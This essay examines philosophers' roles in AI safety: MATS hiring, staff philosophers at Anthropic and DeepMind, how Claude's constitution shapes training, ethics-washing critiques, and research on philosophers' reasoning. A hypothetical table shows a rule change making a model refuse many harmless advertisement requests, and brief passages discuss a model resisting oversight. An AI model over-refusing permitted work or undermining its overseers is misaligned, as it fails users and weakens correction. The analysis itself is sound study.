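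Selection for technical skill may also have drawbacks. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A commenter on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed, without giving evidence, that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that mentors mostly don't ask for broad knowledge of the field, and that this may be a weakness in the process. If the commenter is even partly right, MATS is giving employers what they ask for but leaving a skills gap that they don't mention.

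### Whether low demand means low value

Neither round of interviews asked about philosophy as such. In the 2024 study, yams and colleagues limited "AI safety" to technical work and excluded governance, policy and ethics, which left out most work on value specification. They also preferred theoretical work with a strong basis in experiments. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, objected that careful philosophy is technical work. The reader also complained that research within the current approach focuses on problems that are easy to study rather than those that matter most, a complaint John Wentworth later made too.

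MATS also chose the organisations itself, and Teichman describes his results as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. Interviewing different people, especially more who had failed to get funding for an unusual idea, might have produced a different ranking.

Even so, employers' views are evidence about value. Kidd said that people he regards as typical Connectors, who now run research groups, had made it clear to him that they already had too many ideas and needed people to carry them out. These people clearly don't despise ideas, so their testimony carries some weight. But they founded their groups because they believed in their own ideas, and would probably be slow to see that they needed different ones.

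Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals rather than lawyers. Kidd replied that this underrates Iterators, who form their own hypotheses and need good judgement, as he did when he was a physicist working within established theories. He also asked how people who dismiss every current approach would recognise a good new idea. The question is fair, and a philosopher could help answer it by working out what a solution would have to do.

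The alternative explanation is that conceptual work helps many employers a little, but doesn't help any one of them enough to justify hiring a philosopher. Suppose ten research groups all use the same confused definition of deception, and each will waste £20,000 on experiments because of it. A philosopher paid £80,000 could sort out the definition and save the groups £200,000 in total. No group would spend £80,000 to save £20,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay, since it could read the resulting paper for free. An interviewer would find no demand for the philosopher, although the field as a whole would gain from hiring one.

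The funders who told MATS in 2024 about supporting independent researchers did not want more Connectors than employers did, although funders exist partly to pay for work like this. They thought there were plenty of talented applicants, and wanted more proposals on a few established research directions rather than many speculative ones. This is a real problem for the alternative explanation, but it may be out of date, because Kidd said in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had recently done very well at supporting new approaches.

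Funders and employers may also agree because they listen to the same people. Kidd said that MATS chose its mentors through a committee made up of the kind of experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted about its own grants. Haimes suggested that this let funding determine the choice of mentors, but Kidd disagreed and said the funder trusted MATS's process. If a few dozen researchers advise the funder, choose the mentors and run the organisations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately, even if everyone acts in good faith.

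A funder could test which explanation is right by paying the full salaries of, say, ten philosophers for two years and offering to place them at research organisations. It would also have to pay for supervisors' time, since organisations might otherwise refuse only because nobody was free to supervise. If most organisations still declined, or accepted and then ignored the philosophers' work, that would suggest the work had little value to them. If several groups changed their experiments because of the work, but none would pay for a philosopher once the grant ended, the lack of demand would look more like a funding problem.

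The funder could also ask experienced researchers to rate the philosophers at the start, keep the ratings sealed, and compare them with what each philosopher had achieved five years later. If the ratings didn't predict those achievements, employers would be right to be wary of any one applicant, even if the best were very valuable. A funder who could support many philosophers at once would then be better placed to take the risk.

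## Philosophers on the staff of AI companies

MATS found that research organisations rarely wanted another person with big ideas, but its interviews left out most work on value specification, for which a few AI companies have been hiring philosophers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic employed several, according to Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. By June, Clark said, the company had hired "a whole bunch of them" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026).

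Benjamin Sutherland, who covered AI companies' hiring of philosophers for *The Economist*, couldn't get good figures for how many they employ. In an NPR interview, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (WEKU, 2026), he said that the posts seemed fairly senior and that the philosophers write the documents that shape how models behave.

### Who works where

Observer describes the jobs of Askell, Carlsmith, Gabriel and Shevlin. The Daily Nous list, updated in July 2026, includes the other six people in this table.

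| Philosopher | Company | Company work or main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic, since 2021 | Leads work on Claude's character |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic, since 2025 | Claude's character |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | Decision theory, and whether language models have beliefs |
| Jackson Kernion | Anthropic | Training methods |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic, announced July 2026 | Alignment and character |
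| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind, since 2017 | Aligning AI with human values |
| Julia Haas | Google DeepMind | Moral competence in language models |
| Adam Bales | Google DeepMind | Decision theory and arguments about AI risk |
| Arianna Manzini | Google DeepMind | Ethics of AI assistants |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind, since May 2026 | Machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI |

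The category of staff philosopher has loose boundaries. Daily Nous also says that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has mentored fellows at FIG, works at DeepMind. One of its readers added Heather Whitney, a lawyer at Anthropic who has completed all of a philosophy doctorate at New York University (NYU) except the dissertation, though the company presumably pays her for legal advice.

Some of the work isn't about safety. Sutherland said companies want philosophers to make models reason better and to make them safer, though he thought safety mattered more. A philosopher who teaches a model to build longer arguments improves the product but may not reduce harm. Shevlin's work on consciousness is harder to classify. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, told Observer that companies must avoid repeating past "moral errors", but that granting rights to AI systems too early could make them harder to control.

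### What OpenAI has

Neither the press nor Daily Nous's readers have identified a philosopher now working at OpenAI. In April 2026, Liang reported in *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap* that the company still treated safety largely as an engineering problem. Its former staff include Askell, Whitney, who was copyright counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who left in 2024 and has since criticised the company.

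In a September 2025 interview, Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman where ChatGPT's moral views came from. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" and people who had thought about the ethics of technology, and that he was the person to hold accountable for the final decisions. So the "hundreds" were advisers, and some of them may not have been philosophers. Moneywise reported that OpenAI had consulted them, but The Week wrote that it had employed them.

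Advice on that scale can still amount to little work. If 300 people each gave OpenAI two hours, that would be 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. An adviser who comments on a draft also doesn't usually see how the model behaves after training on it. But OpenAI has published a long specification that covers many of the same questions as Anthropic's constitution, so somebody there is doing value specification, whatever their degree is in.

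### How a draft becomes behaviour

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026, is the best-documented case of philosophers' writing entering a model.

The process starts with a draft, which Askell led, working with Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky. Only Askell and Carlsmith are philosophers. Olah is known for interpretability research and Kaplan trained as a physicist. The group had to decide which matters to settle by a fixed rule and which to leave to Claude's judgement. They set few fixed rules, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They left most other matters, such as the advertisement for the car with failing brakes, to judgement and explained their reasons at length.

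Press accounts of the constitution's sources are unreliable. The Week writes that it drew on Immanuel Kant, Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA*, in Argentina's El Destape, gives a similar account. The declaration and Apple's terms were sources for Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of short principles. The 2026 version is a long essay written from scratch.

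Sutherland thinks Claude's attention to honesty has a deontological structure, meaning that it is built on fixed prohibitions. He expects more of this as governments regulate AI, because he thinks laws forbid acts regardless of intent or outcome. Some laws do, but many depend on intent. Someone who sells a car knowing that its brakes are faulty, and hides it, is in much more trouble than a seller who never noticed the fault. So a company that writes rules to fit the law will still need a model that can judge what people know and mean to do.

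Other people then object to the draft. Anthropic asked outside experts and several Claude models for comments, and made some changes in response. Some disagreements remain in the published text. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude's ethical judgement told it to. The company admits that it finds this uncomfortable and lists it among the problems it hasn't solved. A philosopher is useful at this stage for noticing that two passages conflict and explaining what the company would have to give up to reconcile them.

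In 2022 Anthropic introduced a training method called constitutional AI, in a paper whose many authors included Askell and Kernion. A model answered a request, criticised its own answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, and those choices supplied the reward for further training. Anthropic now also trains Claude to predict and understand the constitution, and uses the text to generate and grade training examples. In the example of the car sale, a model might write hundreds of versions of the seller's request, draft several replies to each, and grade the replies by how well they weigh the buyer's safety against the seller's wishes. A vague sentence in the constitution can therefore affect a very large number of grades.

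Testing shows whether the result is as intended. For example, engineers could give a model 1,000 requests for advertisements that hide a dangerous fault and 1,000 for advertisements that only leave out some scratches.

| | Writes the dangerous advertisement | Refuses the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule changes | 120 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| After the rule changes | 10 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

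The new wording prevents 110 dangerous advertisements and turns away 280 more honest sellers, or about two and a half for each dangerous advertisement prevented. Engineers can measure both numbers, but that doesn't settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The answer depends partly on how many of the company's real requests are dangerous. If only one request in a thousand hides a serious fault, the new wording turns away thousands of honest sellers for every dangerous advertisement it prevents.

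The last step is to revise the constitution, which Anthropic expects to keep changing. The company writes that parts of it will probably look wrong later, perhaps deeply wrong. If the test results match the table, Anthropic might add a sentence about trivial defects, then train and test again.

Outsiders can't tell how much any one sentence of the constitution affects Claude's behavior. If Claude refuses the seller, the cause could be the constitution, human ratings of earlier answers, or the text it was first trained on. Anthropic could find out by training two copies of a small model, one with the passage and one without, and comparing them. Without such experiments, outsiders can say only that the philosophers' text is an input to training, though that is already more influence than most academic papers have.

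### Haas's research on moral competence

At Google DeepMind, Julia Haas studies how to tell whether a model is good at moral reasoning. She places this research before the stage at which a company decides how a product should behave. In 2026, Haas and colleagues, including Gabriel and Manzini, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

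The difference matters in cases that nobody tested. A model might refuse to write the car advertisement because it has learned that the words "brakes" and "failing" often come before a refusal. It would pass a test made of such requests but still help a seller who wrote that the car "takes its time to stop".

Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties for anyone trying to test competence:

- a model may imitate moral reasoning that it has read, without doing any;
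- moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and small details can change which ones matter;
- people in different places hold different moral views, so a model with users all over the world can't simply match one community's answers.

They propose a set of tests, some of which are meant to expose a model's mistakes. In the car example, a tester could change details that should make no difference, such as the colour or the order of the sentences, and see whether the answer changes. The tester could then change something that should matter, for instance by making the buyer a scrap dealer who already knows about the brakes. A competent model would respond only to the second kind of change. The third difficulty affects scoring, because a good test would have to accept several answers to some questions.

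This research programme has not yet produced a finished test. It needs philosophers to say which details are relevant, and programmers to produce and run thousands of variations. It also takes more steps to affect a product than Askell's work does, because someone has to build the tests, a product team has to adopt them, and the company has to change a model that fails. Ord's doubt about whether anyone would use philosophers' work therefore applies more to Haas's research than to the constitution, even though both come from inside a company. But other companies and universities can use a published testing method, so its benefits aren't limited to one company's models.

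### How they got their jobs

In 2017 Iason Gabriel was a 33-year-old political philosopher at Oxford who divided his time between teaching and international development. A friend told him to apply to DeepMind, according to Baird's *Guardian* profile, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (2026). For a time he was the only philosopher at a leading AI company. *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, published by The Next Web, describes his task as foreseeing the ethical effects of the technology his colleagues were racing to build.

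Most of the others were working closer to AI when they moved. Askell came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Carlsmith came after seven years at Open Philanthropy. Bales had worked at the Global Priorities Institute. Levinstein had written on decision theory with Nate Soares of MIRI. Shevlin was associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness*. The companies have mostly recruited from a small circle of people who already knew the subject and often each other. This is understandable, since MATS also found that employers rely heavily on references from people they trust, but it does little to help philosophers in departments where nobody works on AI get hired.

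These philosophers needed different amounts of technical skill. Gabriel's background was in political theory. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, the former PIBBSS fellow, had tested methods meant to detect from a model's internal computations whether it believes a statement. They found that the methods failed in simple cases, such as when someone added the word "not", and argued that the methods also had conceptual problems. That work required both experiments and philosophy. Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Business Insider that not every problem in AI is technical, and that philosophers are trained to define difficult concepts and defend arguments about values. The doctoral student on Daily Nous had that kind of training but kept finding adverts that also demanded programming.

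Cycorp, an older company, wanted a skill that many philosophers already had. It spent decades building a giant database of common sense, and employed philosophers as "ontological engineers" to write it. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, worked there for a year after his doctorate. He recalled on Daily Nous that the company cared most about whether he could put statements and chains of reasoning into predicate logic, a formal language for saying which things have which properties and relations. Jon Curtis, who worked there for 20 years, gave the example of stating that Snoopy is Charlie Brown's pet, from which a program can conclude that Charlie Brown has a pet. O'Keefe was ready for the job because he had taught logic, but nothing in an ordinary philosophy degree prepares people as directly for work on language models.

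### What the jobs pay

The most detailed salary figures come from Business Insider and also appear in Zakon.kz's *До $400 тысяч готовы платить ИИ-компании людям с неожиданной профессией*. Senior posts in AI ethics, safety and governance can pay a base salary of $250,000 to $400,000. Google DeepMind advertised for a manager to work on the emerging effects of AI, offering $212,000 to $231,000 and asking for at least five years' experience in the area.

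The Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts the median pay of philosophy graduates at $52,000 early in their careers and about $80,000 mid-career. The senior posts would therefore pay roughly three to five times that mid-career median. Observer cites another official figure, a 2023 median of $65,000 for people with bachelor's degrees in philosophy or religion, compared with $70,000 for graduates in general.

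This comparison overstates the gap for the philosophers who work at these companies. The medians cover everyone who studied philosophy, including many who went into unrelated work, while the company philosophers mostly have doctorates and years of research experience. A professor's salary would be a fairer comparison. The top of the range also includes ethics, safety and governance posts that lawyers and engineers compete for, so it is not the usual salary for a philosopher.

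Journalists have also linked the hires to unemployment figures. The New York Fed's unemployment rates for 2024 were 5.1% for philosophy graduates and 7% for computer science graduates. AI companies can't have caused much of that difference, because each has probably hired fewer than ten philosophers. The figures are better evidence about the job market for programmers. A student who chose philosophy hoping to work at Anthropic would be competing with people like Lederman, who was already an established academic.

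### The charge that the hires are for show

Critics call it "ethics-washing" when a company hires ethicists to look responsible without changing what it does. Camilo Pino, a Chilean philosopher who has written two books on the subject, told El Destape that AI companies hire most of their philosophers for that reason. The Week, drawing on a report in *Wired*, suggests that the hires also advertise the product. If a model is so advanced that serious thinkers have to study it, customers and investors may conclude that it is worth a lot of money.

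The record of earlier ethics initiatives at technology companies supports the critics. Google set up an internal ethics board around the time it bought DeepMind in 2014. Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Microsoft created its Aether committee in 2017. Ben Eubanks, a research director at a consultancy, told Business Insider that such boards often turned out to be a facade and that companies usually put commercial success first. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, whose members included Luciano Floridi, and dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against another member. Deborah Johnson, a pioneer of computer ethics, thinks companies care more about displaying responsibility than taking it, and doubts that they will listen to anyone who slows them down.

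Defenders reply that the new jobs differ from earlier corporate ethics jobs. Susanna Schellenberg, a philosopher at Rutgers, told Business Insider that earlier corporate ethicists gave advice, whereas philosophers at the leading AI companies help make the product itself by writing specifications and principles for models. A manager can ignore an ethics board's memo by doing nothing, but the company would have to change a model's training to ignore a document used to grade its training examples. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring people who probe the issues, not people suited to public relations. He knows the work, but he isn't a neutral judge because he supervised Shevlin's doctorate.

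Schellenberg's reply is convincing for Askell and Carlsmith, but much less so for philosophers whose companies haven't said what happens to their work. It also answers only part of the charge. A philosopher can influence how a model talks to a worried teenager without having any say over whether the company releases a dangerous model. Schuett writes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that a board could reduce risk by advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Only interpreting principles is much like what the philosophers in the table do. A company that took ethics seriously might want both a board and staff philosophers, since employing philosophers to write its rules wouldn't give anyone independent a say over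 releases.

A company's willingness to act against its own interests is a better test of its sincerity than its job titles. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, said that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it. But he pointed out, in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), that Anthropic had refused to let the American government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put the company in conflict with the Pentagon. This is good evidence that Anthropic holds some principles it won't give up for a contract, but weak evidence of its philosophers' influence, because executives make such decisions and might have made the same one without them.

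### Hurry and independence

A philosopher at a company has to work at the company's speed. The Week relays a worry from *The Atlantic* that careful thought doesn't suit the pace of AI, and that bad incentives will produce a rush of poor work. Thornley told Dai that a serious attempt at one of the questions on his list would probably take a book. A company that releases several models a year can't wait that long, so its philosophers have to settle on a defensible answer and move on. Anthropic concedes much of this in its constitution, where it writes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and under less commercial pressure.

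Rushed writing does the most harm where mistakes are hard to correct, such as in a passage about when a model may resist its overseers. Outsiders can't tell whether philosophers at AI companies spend most of their time on such passages.

The other worry is independence. The Week asks whether a pay cheque from a profit-making AI company might compromise a philosopher's research. This could happen without any censorship. A philosopher with two good projects may choose the one that will please colleagues, and after ten years of such choices may have written nothing the company would dislike. H. Mustafa Akyol makes a related argument in an essay that The Philosopher (2026) introduced in *Your Sunday Read* on 18 October. He thinks institutional pressure can turn people who question an organisation's aims into people who carry them out, and that ethical audits are no substitute for asking whether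 the aims are right.

El Destape complains that company philosophers kept silent during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and while AI was gaining the kind of power that the researcher Jacob Coxon warned could kill everyone. The article imagines hundreds of philosophers in Silicon Valley, but each company has only a few, so their silence is less strange than it seems. They may have agreed with the company, been cautious, or argued in private. Kokotajlo, who has philosophical training, did speak out, but most freely after leaving OpenAI. Companies could make this easier by guaranteeing that staff philosophers may publish criticism. Those who keep a university post already have some protection, since they would still have a job if they fell out with the company.

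### Whether the hires ease the shortage

At least four of the ten people in the table (Askell, Carlsmith, Bales and Shevlin) were already working on AI or its risks for another organisation when their present employer hired them, so their moves added nobody to the field. The moves may still have made their work more useful. Dai wanted companies to have philosophical oversight, and someone who writes the rules for Claude is better placed to provide it than someone who publishes articles about such rules. The post at DeepMind may also have kept Bales in the field, because the Global Priorities Institute has closed.

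David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at NYU, says in Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters* that demand for philosophers with training in AI may exceed supply, and he now encourages his students to go into the field. That is compatible with the experience of the doctoral student, whose training hadn't covered programming. Lederman's hiring suggests that a company will also hire an established philosopher from a university. The shortage may therefore be worst among junior candidates, who have to show technical skill because they don't yet have a reputation.

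As Leiter Reports objected, the numbers do not seem to support Floridi's description of a haemorrhage from universities. The people on the Daily Nous list moved over many years, and they number less than a tenth of the philosophy doctorates that American universities award in a single year.

Some philosophers who work in industry also keep academic posts or return to academia. Shevlin is keeping his Cambridge posts part time, including joint leadership of a new master's course in AI ethics and society. Lederman, who has been on leave from the University of Texas and teaching at NYU, says he will go on teaching there. David Kinney did research at Google for over a year while holding academic jobs at Yale and then Washington University in St. Louis, and Pak-Hang Wong went into industry and then returned to academia. Lisa Miracchi Titus is closer to what Floridi describes. She gave up a tenured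 post at the University of Pennsylvania and now works on AI policy at Meta.

Company hiring could harm the field mainly by taking away teachers. Few philosophers know enough about AI to supervise a doctorate on it, and companies want to hire those few. Suppose one of them would have supervised ten doctoral students over the next twenty years, three of whom would have gone into AI safety. The company gets the philosopher's own work now, but the field loses most of the work those three students would have done later. That is a good exchange if advanced AI is five years away, but probably not if it is thirty years away. Arrangements like Shevlin's and Lederman's avoid some of the loss, and a company that wanted more philosophers later could pay for such arrangements to continue.

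Robert Long, who leads Eleos AI, told Observer that posts at the leading companies were unlikely to change the philosophy job market much by themselves. He expected the growth of research centres on AI and ethics to help more, though not enough to make looking for a job much less stressful. Those centres can also train people, which the companies have mostly left to others.

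## What studies show about the effects of philosophical training

Employers who look for trained philosophers presumably expect them to judge better, argue better or both. Tests of professional philosophers' moral judgement have mostly had discouraging results. The evidence about reasoning is more favourable, but the largest study covers undergraduates, and good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy in the first place.

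### Moral judgements that depend on the order of the cases

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In a case called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy person into its path. Whether someone thinks the two acts are equally bad or Push is worse, their verdict shouldn't depend on which case they read first. If it does, psychologists call this an order effect.

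The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) looked for order effects in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy and mostly came from well-ranked departments. The table, based on figures from Schwitzgebel (2011, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*), shows how many people in each group judged the two acts equally good or bad.

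| Group | Read Switch first | Read Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

Opinions about Push are fairly stable, but people who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match. The philosophers did this at least as much as everyone else. The 25-point shift in the last row comes from only 91 people and could easily be off by ten points or more, but it is no evidence that ethicists are more stable. Two other kinds of case gave similar results. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

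In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better if they answered more carefully. They surveyed 497 philosophers, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effects were no smaller. Across the whole study, 24% of those who read Switch first rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who read Switch second.

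Among professors who specialised in ethics, the figures were 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. Some participants here read a version in which a lever drops the person in front of the trolley. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that specialists do worse. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about these cases did no better.

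The 2015 study also varied the wording of a choice between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. In one wording, Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. The other wording describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that 600 people die under Program A. Among philosophers, 79% preferred Program B when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

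One suggestion is that some of this might be reasonable because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second such choice people faced, but answers to that choice moved back towards an even split.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of cases also changes the principles that people accept, which would be more serious for someone who writes rules. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first went on to endorse the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

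### Replications

In the preregistered study *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Half the participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The other half rated the same claim with the ending "the fisherman being killed".

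Across all five cases, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but not by a statistically significant amount. When each case was tested separately, philosophers were clearly biased only in the disease problem, whereas laypeople were also biased by the shark wording. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage for philosophers, but the finding is fragile. With five tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance of at least one positive result even if no bias exists. Wiegmann accepted that the shark result would not be statistically significant after correcting for this, though he still expected it to replicate.

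Some of the evidence that philosophers' judgments are biased has also failed to replicate. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in philosophers or laypeople.

One reader asked whether judgements about short written dilemmas show how anyone would act in real life. The concern is fair for ethics in general, but it matters less here because someone who writes rules for an AI assistant also spends much of the day judging short written cases. However, that person has weeks to reconsider and colleagues to argue with, so a 15-second delay is a poor test of what those weeks achieve.

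### Whether the expertise lies in arguments

Among defenders of philosophical expertise, Rini (2015) objects in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers already knew the trolley cases and laypeople didn't, so the two groups were doing different tasks. The philosophers might simply have recalled old answers. But recalled answers shouldn't depend on the order of the questions, and in the 2015 experiment, philosophers who knew the cases showed order effects as large as those of philosophers who didn't. Rini's point is still a good reason to use unfamiliar cases in future studies.

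The main defence of philosophers' expertise is now based on their skill in building and testing arguments, not on the claim that their first judgements are special. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2018) distinguishes several kinds of philosophical expertise and recommends testing each separately. There is some evidence for skill with arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite Kuhn's 1991 finding that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. *Philosophers linguistic expertise* (2022) reports that academic philosophers used concepts better than psychology undergraduates, though a bias in how people interpret words affected both groups about equally.

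If the defence is right, a company should rely on philosophers more for noticing that two rules conflict, or that a definition of lying does not cover the advertisement for the car with failing brakes, than for deciding how bad it is to write the advertisement. Noticing such problems depends mostly on argument, while deciding how bad something is depends more on first judgements, which may change if the philosopher has just read a much worse request. The company can reduce that problem with little effort by giving several people the cases in different random orders and looking at where they disagree.

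The two skills overlap, though. A counterexample refutes a definition only if people judge the example correctly, so conceptual analysis depends on judgements that may be unstable. Philosophers have to check those judgements as well as the logic.

The similarly educated academics in the 2015 study's comparison group were just as biased as the philosophers, so these findings don't show that technical researchers are better judges.

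### Selection and training

People who have studied philosophy score well on tests of reasoning. This could be because philosophy taught them to reason, because people who reason well choose philosophy, or both. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the earlier research and concluded that it couldn't separate these explanations. They also tested students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, with questions such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes. The students scored far above the general population before the course could have taught them much.

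If selection explains most of the difference, a fellowship should test applicants' reasoning directly and pay little attention to their degree, since an engineer who reasons well would do as well. If training explains it, the field could also teach the skill to its existing technical researchers.

Testing students at the start and end of a degree helps to separate the effect of studying philosophy from differences that already existed. Suppose philosophy students start university with an average of 60 on some test and leave with 75, while other students start with 50 and leave with 60. Anyone who compared only the final scores would attribute the 15-point gap to philosophy. But if the other students who started at 60 left with 70, philosophy might explain only five points.

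*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) makes this kind of comparison using surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test, and some also reported scores on the GRE and LSAT, which graduate and law schools use. Later cohorts rated their own habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour, and their openness to other views.

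Students who chose philosophy clearly differed from other students to begin with. A student one standard deviation above average on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The odds were 34% greater for a student that far above average on the habits-of-mind scale, and 13% greater for one that far above average on openness. Math scores made no significant difference.

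Philosophy majors still did better on most measures after Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for where students had started.

| Measure | Advantage of philosophy majors | In standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 33 points (573 against 540) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 2 points (157 against 155) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of mind | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |
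| GRE quantitative | No significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |

The largest of these advantages is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a philosophy major would have about a 63% chance of scoring higher on the GRE verbal test than a student from another major with the same SAT scores. A recruiter who chose between them by degree alone would often pick the weaker reasoner.

Only some students take the GRE or LSAT, so philosophy majors might have scored well because only the best of them took the tests. Prinzing and Vazquez found no evidence that high SAT scores predicted taking the tests more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students. A second statistical method, which also accounted for income, parents' education and political views, gave almost the same results.

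Adjusting for SAT scores does not fully account for logical reasoning, the skill that matters most here for AI safety, because the SAT has no section on it. Some of the LSAT advantage could therefore come from logical ability that students already had. Students also chose their own majors, and those who chose philosophy may have been keener to improve. The habits-of-mind scores are self-reported, and four years of hearing that philosophers are open-minded might change how students rate themselves without changing anything else. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a summary for general readers, that the American Philosophical Association paid for the research. The association has an obvious interest in the results, but this is no reason to dismiss them, particularly as the code is public.

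There is decent evidence for both selection and training. The study doesn't show how much of the original gap each explains, because it measures selection as the odds of choosing a major and the later advantage as differences in scores.

The result is also hard to apply to AI safety because recruits usually have, or are working towards, a higher degree, and philosophers' advantage may not last that long. *What the Evidence Says about whether Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* (2023), which describes the earlier review, notes that the advantage in reasoning and open-mindedness did not appear at the highest levels of education. A philosopher with a doctorate may therefore reason no better in general than a physicist with one, though the philosopher will know far more about ethics.

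Even if a four-year philosophy degree has benefits, a short course for engineers may not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which 40 hours of lectures on formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest comparing philosophy majors with minors to see whether less training has a smaller effect.

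### A direct test

None of these experiments gave philosophers and technical researchers the same piece of AI safety work. In July 2026, The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2026) posted a call for participants in a new study of philosophers' intuitions by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe, but that study is also about thought experiments. To learn whether philosophers write better rules for AI models, a funder would have to pay for a different kind of trial.

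The trial could use a set of rules for an AI assistant that helps people write advertisements. The organisers would plant 20 flaws in the rules, including conflicting rules, definitions with loopholes, and instructions that a model is likely to misapply. Philosophers would devise ten of the flaws and engineers the other ten, so that neither group designs the whole test. Each participant would work alone for four hours, listing the flaws and rewriting the rules.

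The organisers would then give each rewritten text to the same model and record its answers to 50 new requests. Without seeing these answers, the text's author would mark how the model should respond to each request. Comparing the intended responses with the model's answers would show whether the rules express what their author meant. People who didn't know the author's background would separately judge whether the intended responses were reasonable, because a clear rule can still be a bad one. Putting the rules in a prompt is much cheaper than training on them, but it wouldn't reveal wording that has odd effects in training, which engineers might be better at spotting. The organisers could check for such effects by training small models on a random sample of the texts.

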